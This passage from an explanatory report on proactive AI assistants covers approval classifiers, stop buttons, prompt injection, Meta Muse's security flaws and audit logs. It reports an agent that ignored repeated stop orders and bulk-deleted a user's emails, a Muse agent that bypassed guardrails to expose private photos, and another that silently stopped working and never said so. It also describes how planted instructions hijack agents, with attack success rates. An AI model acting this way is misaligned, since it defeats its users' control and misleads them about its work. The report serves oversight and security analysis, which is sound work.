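| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% | — |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% | — |

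The 17% figure is the most relevant one for an assistant that goes too far while trying to help. It is also the least certain, because it represents about nine actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, which didn't amount to permission to overwrite the project's history.

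This kind of mistake could be common with personal assistants, whose standing permissions are often vague. For example, a traveller who wrote "tell whoever I am meeting" gave a kind of consent to emailing a job interviewer, so a check for consent will find that sentence and may end there.

OpenAI built a similar check, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. The agent's sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other three.

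The example shows how much less often users have to answer, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Auto-review's approval rate of about 99% is higher than the 97% that Anthropic took as a sign of careless users. An approval rate is little evidence of how well a person or a model reviews actions unless someone also plants or identifies harmful actions and counts how many are approved.

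Anthropic had a model grade real Claude Code sessions for harm, using only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the automatic check but is not conclusive, because people who choose different modes may also do different work.

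All these figures concern programming. An expert can often recognize a dangerous shell command by looking at it, but a harmful email may be polite and addressed to the wrong person. Error rates for email could be considerably higher, so Duet's users can't count on the classifier to catch 89% of bad messages.

### Three policies compared

An assistant could ask the user about every action, ask only about risky ones, or let a second model decide. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 actions in a month, 10 of them harmful. A user who is asked about all 1,000 soon stops reading the questions and catches only 1 harmful action. If the assistant asks only about the 50 actions that a rule marks as risky, 8 of which are harmful, the user reads the questions more carefully and catches 4. The second model catches 8 of the 10 harmful actions and wrongly blocks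 about 4 of the 990 harmless ones.

| Policy | Harmful actions missed | Needless questions | Harmless actions blocked | Actions that wait for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 9 | 990 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask by risk | 6 | 42 | 0 | 50 |
| Second model decides | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Second model checks everything, and user decides risky actions | About 1 | About 42 | 4 | About 44 |

Asking every time does worst on these assumptions, but the user would miss only one harmful action if they caught 9 in 10. A careful person with a new assistant and few tasks might manage that for a week. The advantage of asking by risk depends on people reading questions more carefully when they get fewer of them. If the user still caught only 1 in 10, they would miss about nine harmful actions under this policy too.

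The combined policy assumes that the user and the model make unrelated mistakes, which is too optimistic. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too, so combining the two checks helps less than the table suggests.

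Counting missed actions also ignores how harmful each one is, which the expected-utility rule would take into account. Suppose one of the ten harmful actions is a mistaken payment of $5,000 and the others cost $20 each. If the second model decides alone, it has a 20% chance of letting the payment through, for an expected loss of $1,000. If the user also has to approve payments and catches half the bad ones, the expected loss falls to $500. Also asking the user about the $20 actions would save very little. Anthropic similarly advises programmers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

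Delay matters more for some actions than for others. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the automatic check may slightly increase the cost and time of each action. Asking the user can take much longer, since a question sent at 11 p.m. may go unanswered until breakfast. By then, the last seat on an earlier flight may be gone, but a refund claim can wait if the store's price-match offer runs for another week.

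The combined policy is probably the best choice for most users if the list of risky actions stays short. The list should include payments and emails to people the assistant has never written to before. Small refund claims could go out after the harness automatically confirms that the address matches the one on the receipt.

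## How a running assistant is stopped and its actions undone

Users also need a way to stop an assistant that has already started, because approval gates let some bad actions through and users change their minds. Suppose that on Tuesday night the assistant has emailed the client in Boston to ask for a later start and is booking the 8:40 flight. It will change the traveller's car hire next, and a check of the airline's website is scheduled for 6 a.m. While the flight is being booked, the traveller remembers that the client has moved the meeting to Friday and taps "stop".

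Fully stopping the assistant takes four operations. Ending the current step interrupts the booking. Cancelling queued and scheduled work prevents the 6 a.m. check and the change to the car hire. Revoking account access keeps the assistant out of the traveller's email and airline account from then on. Reversing completed actions means cancelling the seat, if the booking went through, and writing to the client again.

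A stop button may end only the current step. OpenAI tells users they can pause a dot at any time, but pausing an assistant can't recall an email it has already sent.

### When the stop arrives during a tool call

If the traveller taps "stop" while the model is still writing its booking request, the harness can discard the text before anything is sent to the airline. If the request has already reached the airline, the harness can stop waiting for a reply, but the airline may still sell the seat, so the harness should check before it reports that the booking didn't happen.

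On Claude Managed Agents, the business customer's software stops a session by sending an interrupt event, which the harness handles. According to Anthropic, this cuts off a model's response immediately but can take longer while a tool is running. The interrupted session then has the same recorded stop reason as one that finished normally, so an app that checks only this reason could show the traveller an interrupted job as finished.

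If the traveller types "stop" as an ordinary chat message, it waits in a queue behind earlier events, and the model then has to interpret it correctly and comply. An interrupt is more dependable because the program that runs the loop stops calling the model and its tools. This works even if the model misinterprets the situation or would otherwise continue the task.

An interrupt may not stop workflow runs, which are jobs that an agent on this platform can start. Anthropic's *Session operations* tells developers to send a message asking the agent to stop its runs, or to wait until they finish. Stopping them early therefore depends again on the model's cooperation. Deleting the session is a poor alternative, because the platform won't delete one that is still running, and deletion permanently removes the session's events and files, which the agency may need to work out what to undo.

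Stop buttons that rely on the business customer's app, such as Slack's, can also mislead users. When a user clicks "stop", Slack itself halts any reply still appearing on the screen, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, so the agent can look finished while it is still booking a flight. If the developers haven't set up their app to receive stop events, users see only a loading indicator they can't click.

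A script that deletes 500 emails may run as a single tool call, so a harness that checks for a stop only between calls would let it delete all 500. The harness needs to be able to kill the script, or the tool needs to work in small batches.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to do anything until she approved. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction of the agent's history, which removed her instruction to wait.

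The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026), a blogger who reproduced Yue's post, describes Yue's screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

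Yue couldn't use her phone to stop the agent, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. At least one of its commands was meant to move emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so many of the deleted emails were probably recoverable.

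Compaction explains why the agent didn't wait for approval, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. The messages may have waited in a queue while a loop ran inside a single command, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. A stop command in the harness would have worked in either case if it also killed the running command.

Read-only access to Gmail would have prevented the deletions, and it would have been enough for Yue, who wanted only suggestions. If she had later wanted the agent to delete emails, the harness could have held each deletion for her approval, a control that Lambert argues would have stopped this incident. A forced pause after every 20 deletions would have limited the damage even with nobody watching. Yue could probably also have removed the agent's access through her Google account, which works from a phone, but few people would think of that in three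 minutes.

Afterwards the agent wrote an apology and saved a rule to its memory that it must show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule is more likely to survive compaction than a chat message, but it works only if the model follows it.

### Cancelling later work and cutting off access

Stopping the current step does not cancel future work. ChatGPT lists a user's scheduled tasks on one page, where the user can pause or delete them. Deleting the chat that a task came from pauses the task without deleting it, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. The list may also include a task the user didn't write, because connecting a financial account can create a weekly finances update.

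Tasks that respond to events, such as a new email, can run up to 30 times an hour. If the user is away for an hour, a faulty task with permission to send email could send 30 wrong replies.

On Claude Managed Agents, pausing a schedule doesn't stop a session that has already started, so the travel agency has to interrupt that session separately. Developers can still start a run by hand while the schedule is paused. To end a schedule permanently, the agency has to archive it.

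If an assistant keeps going after the user tries to stop it, the user can cut off its access. The safest place to do this is in the connected service, which will then reject the assistant's requests whatever the AI company's software does. Todoist, a to-do list app, treats removing its plugin in ChatGPT and revoking ChatGPT's access in Todoist as separate steps. For websites without a connector, Xcelcor reports that the user has to clear the cookies to end a dot's login before the session expires. Removing the password from the password manager probably won't sign the dot out.

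Revoking access also prevents the assistant from helping to fix what it has done. If the ordinary stop works, the traveller is better off cancelling the remaining work first and leaving the assistant connected to the airline until they know whether there is a seat to cancel.

### Watching a run or approving each step

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people divide their effort between the two, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. They also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from agents that other businesses had built on Claude. For privacy reasons they couldn't read the records themselves, so they had Claude classify them, for example by how risky an action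 was and whether a person was involved.

| | Newer users of Claude Code | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic explains that new users interrupt less often because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and intervene when needed. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The figures predate August, when automatic checks became the default for many users.

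Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions weren't emergencies, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users caught a dangerous action in time. Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it.

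Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval for every action, and that people's ability to intervene effectively is what matters. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer approval prompts, but its later experiment supports the case against requiring approval every time, because paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

The second half is harder to apply to a proactive assistant. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and programmers can test code and often restore an earlier version. Nobody is watching a dot that works at 2 a.m., so its user can intervene only if the harness delays the action until morning or the action can still be undone by then.

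Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. But nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. An assistant that handles its user's correspondence probably takes such actions far more often.

### What can be undone

How easily the user can reverse an action often depends on whether anyone else has seen it or acted on it.

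| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | Delete it | Nothing |
| Change a calendar entry | Restore the old time | Guests may have seen the change and made other plans |
| Send an email | Cancel it during a short delay before it leaves | After the delay, the recipient has a copy and the sender can only write again |
| Make a payment or booking | Cancel it or ask for a refund | Fees, a wait for the money, or the loss of an earlier booking |
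| Delete an email or file | Restore it from the trash | Nothing, unless the trash has been emptied |

Delaying an email is the simplest way to make it reversible. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user clicks "send", which is enough time to catch a mistake noticed immediately but doesn't help if an assistant sends the email while the user is asleep. An assistant could hold its overnight emails until 7 a.m. for the user to review. Urgent messages would need an exception, such as one to a client who is about to leave for the airport.

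A recycle bin does the same for deletions, as long as the assistant can't empty it. The Gmail access that ChatGPT requests doesn't let it bypass the trash, so a user whose assistant wrongly deletes 500 emails normally has weeks to restore them. Version history similarly protects documents that an assistant overwrites.

Spending caps limit a loss but don't reverse it, and they may cover only some kinds of spending. The budget on a Claude Managed Agents session limits the cost of running the agent, so a $20 budget wouldn't prevent it from buying a $900 ticket. The work resumes automatically when someone raises the budget, so if the agent reached its limit because it was stuck in a loop, the agency should fix the loop before raising the budget.

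Purchases need a separate limit in the wallet, the payment card or the harness. The limit should cover total spending as well as each purchase. Otherwise, the traveller's permission to spend up to $100 more on an earlier flight would allow up to $300 if the airline rescheduled three times.

Refunds often restore less than the user had before. US airlines have long had to let customers cancel without a penalty within 24 hours of booking, but only for flights booked at least a week ahead, so a seat bought on Tuesday for Thursday doesn't qualify. Even a full refund wouldn't bring back the traveller's original seat if the assistant had already given it up. The assistant should therefore book the new seat before it cancels the old one. If the traveller stops it between those steps, they have two seats and a possible fee, which is better than having no seat.

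Undoing an action is itself an action that can go wrong. If the assistant misunderstood the traveller's plans, its correction to the client may be mistaken too. After a stop, the harness should list the actions that were completed and let the user choose which to reverse.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns from experience could learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong give the example of a robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even though the outdoor work matters more. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, and so doesn't learn to avoid or seek them.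 They proved that Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action assuming the best choices afterwards, can meet this condition. Sarsa, which learns from the choices that actually follow, including forced ones, needs a small change to meet it.

The proofs describe what agents learn in the long run if they keep learning from rewards as they work. A model in a product such as Muse or dots does most of its learning before release, so the risk comes mainly from how the company trains it. For example, if training counts every interrupted task as a failure, the model could learn to finish before anyone objects. An assistant's memory could have a similar effect. If the memory records that the user usually stops the assistant after a progress report, the assistant might send fewer reports.

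An agent that doesn't tend to avoid interruption still needs a stop command that works, so safe interruptibility wouldn't have saved Yue's emails. Companies can test for both problems by interrupting a model partway through many simulated tasks. They would need to check whether the work stops, and whether the model later hurries, hides steps or tries to get around the interruption.

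## Security: hidden instructions, software flaws and data leaks

Stopping an assistant or undoing its work helps only if the user notices something is wrong. An attacker who wants the contents of an inbox will try to hide the attack, and may need only the user's email address to begin.

### How prompt injection works

Suppose the traveller's hotel in Boston sends out a newsletter with a request in pale type at the bottom for any AI assistant reading it to add "Muffin Monday" to the calendar. The traveller's assistant opens the newsletter to look for changes to the booking and adds the event. The traveller never asked for it and may never see the line that caused it.

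This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in an email, web page or file as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the company's rules, the traveller's request and the hotel's newsletter as text in the same input, and has to judge from labels, wording and context which to obey. An ordinary email program normally displays a newsletter without carrying out any instructions in it.

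A proactive assistant reads text written by strangers, holds private data and can send messages, so an instruction hidden in that text could get it to send the private data to a stranger. Removing any one of those abilities would prevent the theft, but it would also make the assistant much less useful for tasks like rebooking flights, which require it to read new email, see the calendar and contact people.

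Data can also leak without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns developers that a model may send a connected service more data than the user expected. For example, an assistant asking the client for a later meeting might paste in the traveller's whole itinerary, including a hospital visit on Friday.

### What each defence stops

AI companies first try to make the model itself resistant to hidden instructions. OpenAI rewarded an earlier agent during training for ignoring malicious instructions, and Sheasha lists awareness of prompt injection among the aims of Meta's training for Muse. Training should stop most crude attempts, such as the muffin line, but it does less against a message that looks like ordinary business. For example, an email that appears to come from the hotel and asks for the traveller's flight number could be an attack or a normal request. OpenAI found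 that the most effective real attacks used social engineering, the methods con artists use on people.

Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will keep looking for the remaining 1%. This is a good reason not to rely on the model alone. The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can reach, and most of the other defences are meant to limit that access.

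The harness can also mark which text comes from outsiders. OpenAI's models give developers' instructions priority over other text, so OpenAI tells developers never to paste an email or web page into those instructions. A stricter method is to let only certain facts through. One step could read the airline's email and pass on just a flight number and a departure time, which leaves no room for a hidden instruction. The departure time could still be false, though, and the method doesn't work for tasks that need the full text, such as summarising a lawyer's letter. For those, the harness can only label the text as coming from outsiders, and the model may still follow instructions hidden in it.

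Isolation limits the damage a misled agent can do. In each Muse user's virtual machine, the agent, its tools and the user's working files are in a walled-off cell, while the security services run outside it. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has no special rights outside, and the cell blocks some of the requests that programs can make to the operating system. If planted text leads the agent to run a harmful program, that program shouldn't be able to switch off the security services or reach another user's machine. But isolation doesn't protect the email and files the agent is already allowed to use, and the isolating software can itself have flaws.

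Muse also keeps real passwords and payment details away from the model, much as Anthropic's platform does. Mathrubhumi describes tokens that stand in for them. For purchases, a service from the payments company Stripe issues Muse a single-use card number, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), so a thief who got the number after the purchase couldn't use it. Hiding credentials mostly stops an attacker from coming back later. An agent can still send email from a mailbox even if it can't read the password.

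Network limits restrict where data can go. Muse's outgoing requests have to pass Sentinel, and OpenAI offers a much stricter option for ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode. This mode stops live web requests from leaving OpenAI's network and lets ChatGPT browse only stored copies of pages, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* explains that the mode targets the last step of an attack, when the data leaves, and doesn't try to catch the planted text. It reached personal accounts in June.

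These limits make an assistant much less useful. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* reports that Lockdown Mode disables ChatGPT's Agent Mode completely. Workplace administrators can still allow selected apps and selected actions within them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. But data could leak through each exception, and an assistant that writes to clients needs at least one.

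The last defence is monitoring. Muse uses separate models and classifiers to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. They can catch attacks that the main model missed, but they can also make mistakes, and some alerts will come too late.

### How often attacks succeed

The published success rates vary widely with the conditions. Most of those below come from Anthropic's own testing. The "safeguards" are extra protections around the model.

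| Model or product | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | — | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan, a security firm | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
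| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with the improved ones |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Planted instructions combined with two software flaws | — | About 50% |

The Opus 5 results, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, are very good, and Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's test. However, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for whatever the testers missed, rather than picking attacks at random. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded last December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic designed Duet around the newer Opus 5.5, so these figures are only a rough guide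 to Duet.

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat reported in February, show how much persistence can help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after about eight tries. Reaching that level took 200 tries, which suggests that attacks succeed easily in some situations and nearly always fail in others. No attack succeeded against the same model in the restricted coding environment, so a single "injection rate" for a model means very little.

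Safeguards also vary in quality. In the browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its older safeguards reduced the share of individual attacks that worked only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. These figures aren't comparable with the rates for Opus 4.6, which were measured after 200 attempts.

The attack on ChatGPT Agent is the oldest of these but the most instructive. In July 2025 a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two ordinary software flaws in the product. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined the flaws with planted instructions that hijacked the agent. The combined attack could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build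 more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack, because it depended on flaws in the surrounding software.

Meta's assistant Muse launched on a model called Muse Spark, according to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the clearest public statement of Muse's vulnerability to prompt injection, though in words rather than figures. It acknowledges that when working as an agent, the model, like many of its peers, is susceptible to injection by attackers who adapt their methods. Meta pays outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects one Muse user, so it evidently expects some to succeed.

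### Muse's problems before and after launch

In April, Meta delayed the release of Muse to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said this work let the product "cross the threshold" and meet Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) describes internal posts in which employees were still reporting problems in the week of the launch.

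Some of the posts were about privacy. In one case, Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In another, someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Neither account suggests that an attacker was involved. A firm limit on which photos the second agent could open would probably have helped, but better detection of planted instructions would not, because the agent was apparently just trying to finish the job.

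Other posts described failures that Muse didn't report. An employee had asked it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors and sometimes turned the monitoring off for no apparent reason. This is a serious fault, even though it isn't a leak, because the user would assume that Muse was still watching. Some posts were positive, and one employee found Muse so helpful on a three-week honeymoon that they called it "the third participant".

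Meta didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the specific incidents. Shah said more generally that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake, but that Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe, secure and private as it could. The posts show that these things happened to some of Meta's own testers, but not how often they happen to customers.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that Meta's engineers were also fixing several flaws in the agent's isolation that they had found in the weeks before the release. Some were in the Linux software that runs Muse's virtual machines. A "VM escape" lets a program break out of its virtual machine and reach the underlying computer or other users' machines. According to internal documents and an anonymous Meta source, at least one of the flaws could have let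 an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases.

The matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends to reduce the number of systems that Muse agents could reach and restrict the network addresses the agents could contact. According to an internal post, this work began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on 8 September, so some of the work may have continued after customers had started using it.

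The Meta source described the results as "half-baked protections" rushed out to avoid delaying the launch, and said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". The prediction of a breach is one anonymous person's account of their colleagues' opinions, though the source may well know the system better than the spokesperson. Koebler also points out that a late security push isn't unusual before a major launch. The documents are stronger evidence. They show that the flaws were real and that Meta found them before release.

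An outside researcher reported a separate flaw through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays people who disclose security problems responsibly. The flaw could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, which holds data such as emails and files, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, which the company typically uses for incidents with significant impact. Meta also decided to add a clearer safety warning to Muse, which can help people decide whether to connect their email but doesn't fix the flaw. The company didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

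None of these accounts describes an attacker stealing a customer's data. This is only partly reassuring, because a careful thief would leave few signs and Muse had been out for less than a month when the last report appeared. It was also already a large target by then, as the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks.

### The planned Confidential VM

A user's virtual machine keeps other people out, but Meta runs the computer that hosts it. Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside the virtual machine. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, told *Wired* that the company technically could. Users therefore have to trust Meta to follow its policies and to keep intruders out of its own systems.

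Meta plans to offer a version called Confidential VM. Each machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the processor shields a program's data from the computer's operator. Users would manage the keys on their own devices, so neither Meta nor anyone else could open the machine. This design could also limit the damage from a VM escape, because an intruder who reached the underlying computer should find only encrypted data.

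Users would still have to trust parts of the system. The AI company Cohere sells a similar product to businesses, and its *Security Model* lists what customers rely on, including the processor and its built-in software, the graphics chips that run the model, and a service that verifies which software is running. The graphics chips matter for Muse too, because in the version Meta launched, some of the user's data leaves the virtual machine for the model to process. Meta could in principle read that data unless the model also runs on protected hardware.

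A confidential VM wouldn't stop prompt injection. The agent has to read the traveller's email in plain text to be useful, and if planted text causes it to forward a message, encrypting the machine won't prevent that. Encryption might also make attacks harder to spot, because Meta would see less of what the agent was doing. Keeping the keys on a phone is also a practical problem for an assistant that works at night, since someone must unlock the machine before it can start.

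### Whether always-on operation adds risk

An agent that works only on request encounters a planted instruction when its user happens to send it to a page or email containing one. An always-on assistant reads new email without being asked, so anyone who knows the traveller's address can send it instructions and try again the next day with different wording. If each malicious email independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of fifty would work is nearly 5%.

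The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that more attempts lead to more successful attacks. The effect is probably smaller for email, because a tester can see how the agent responds and adjust, while a stranger sending emails may learn very little from each failure.

Broad instructions from users add to the risk. OpenAI warns that a very broad request, such as telling an agent to review the user's emails and take "whatever action is needed", makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. Proactive assistants are meant to do roughly this kind of work. A narrower request, such as "watch for emails about my flights", makes the model harder to mislead. An attack that succeeds overnight can also continue for hours before anyone notices. A hidden instruction could also affect later tasks if the assistant saves it to memory.

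Good design can reduce some of this risk. Because a dot's background research is read-only, a line planted in an overnight email can't make it send anything. The line could still add a false claim to the morning's suggestions, but the traveller would have a chance to question it. An agent also doesn't have to be always on to be dangerous, since the government team's attack worked on ChatGPT Agent, which people used on request.

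Always-on operation probably raises the risk, mostly because attackers get more chances and users are slower to notice. But the evidence is indirect and doesn't show how large the increase is. Measuring it would require giving the same model, with the same accounts and permissions, the same planted emails in both modes. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest arrangement for the traveller is to let the assistant read overnight but block it from writing to strangers until morning.

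## How actions are recorded and traced to a person

When an assistant works overnight, its user tends to discover mistakes in the morning, from an unfamiliar charge or a puzzled reply. To find out what happened, the user needs an audit log, a time-stamped record of what the assistant saw, decided and did, and whose permission it had.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose the traveller wakes on Wednesday to an $84 charge for switching to the 8:40 flight. They remember limiting such changes to $50, but the AI company says the traveller had allowed anything under $100. This invented log would settle the argument by showing which limit the traveller set.

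| Time | Entry | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Permission saved | P-12, version 1: nearest earlier flight, under $100 more |
| 3 November | Permission changed | P-12, version 2: limit lowered to $50 |
| Tuesday, 11:02:10 p.m. | Trigger | Airline's email: Thursday flight now leaves at noon |
| 11:02:11 p.m. | Versions | Model build 41; harness rules, set 18 |
| 11:02:31 p.m. | Read | Airline's email; Thursday's calendar, with a client meeting at 2 p.m. |
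| 11:03:05 p.m. | Read | Flight search: seat on the 8:40 for $84 more |
| 11:03:09 p.m. | Permission relied on | P-12, version 1 |
| 11:03:12 p.m. | Action | Booking request 7731, sent from the traveller's airline account |
| 11:03:20 p.m. | Result | Airline confirms the seat and charges $84 |

The traveller had once allowed $100 but replaced that permission in November, and the harness relied on the old one. If the log had recorded only that a rebooking permission existed, the traveller would have looked forgetful.

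If the complaint were instead that the assistant missed the client's email moving the meeting to Friday, the "read" entries would show whether it had opened that email. The log must cover everything the assistant read, or a missing entry proves nothing. The recorded result shows whether the booking went through. The model and rule versions help engineers reproduce the fault and find other travellers it affected.

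The harness should write the log because it handles every tool call. A model can misreport its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, or lose details in compaction. The log is much better evidence of what the model did than of why it did it, such as why it preferred one flight to another, because the harness can't record the model's reasons and the model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to them.

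Whoever keeps the log could also change it. A common protection is to give each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that editing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. The keeper could still delete the whole log, or recompute all the codes if nobody else holds a copy of a recent one. Anthropic says transcripts on Claude Managed Agents persist until the business customer deletes them, so a travel agency could erase the evidence in a dispute with a traveller. Sending the traveller a copy of the main entries at the time of each purchase would prevent this.

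### When the agent signs in as the user

The airline's own records may show only that someone used the traveller's account to buy a seat. If a dot signs in with a password from ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password, the two options Ortiz mentions, the airline can't tell whether the traveller, the dot or a thief supplied it. Unusually fast clicking might suggest that software was used, but wouldn't prove it.

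Actions taken through connectors are somewhat easier to trace, because a token identifies the app that uses it. Google can tell ChatGPT's requests from those the traveller makes in Gmail, but the client in Boston sees only an email from the traveller's address.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 30 prominent agents identify themselves. Seven publish stable browser labels and network addresses that websites can check. Six use browser labels like Chrome's and home or local network addresses, so their visits look like a person's. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

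Companies disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Perplexity, which makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant, so it needn't follow the rules websites publish for automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

Agents should probably identify themselves at least when they buy something or write to someone, since people may later need to trace those actions. Perplexity has a point, because people have long let secretaries use their accounts, and a shop that can recognise agents can also block the ones that compare its prices with a rival's. But a shop can ask a secretary what happened, and an agent can visit far more shops in an evening than a secretary can.

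### Separate identities and signed delegation

Anyone can copy a browser label, but a digital signature is much harder to fake. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index that signed its web requests. OpenAI's software signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. A match shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which user was behind it or what that user had allowed.

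Signed delegation fills this gap. The agent has its own identity, and the traveller signs a statement that names the agent, the actions it may take, any spending limit and an end date. The airline checks the signature and the limits, then records the booking as made by the agent on the traveller's behalf. The traveller can withdraw the agent's authority without changing their own password. A standard extension of OAuth already supports part of this, with separate fields for a person and for the software acting for them.

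OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, which would be a small step in this direction. The client could then see that a dot had written the message, but not whether the traveller had authorised it.

Delegation works only with services that agree to check it, and it can't show that the agent chose sensibly within its limits. It could also make users easier to track. If a dot used one permanent identity everywhere, shops could combine records of its visits into a profile of its user. Using a different identifier for each shop would avoid this, but the AI company would still need to be able to link each identifier to a user in a dispute.

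### Payments, from mandate to proof

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies signed delegation to purchases. Its first version uses three types of mandate, which are digitally signed records of what someone agreed to.

| Mandate | What it records | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the agent may buy, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time | Purchases while the user is away |
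| Cart | The exact items and price | Purchases that the user approves on the spot |
| Payment | The payment, whether an agent took part and whether the user was present | Helps the bank and card network judge the risk |

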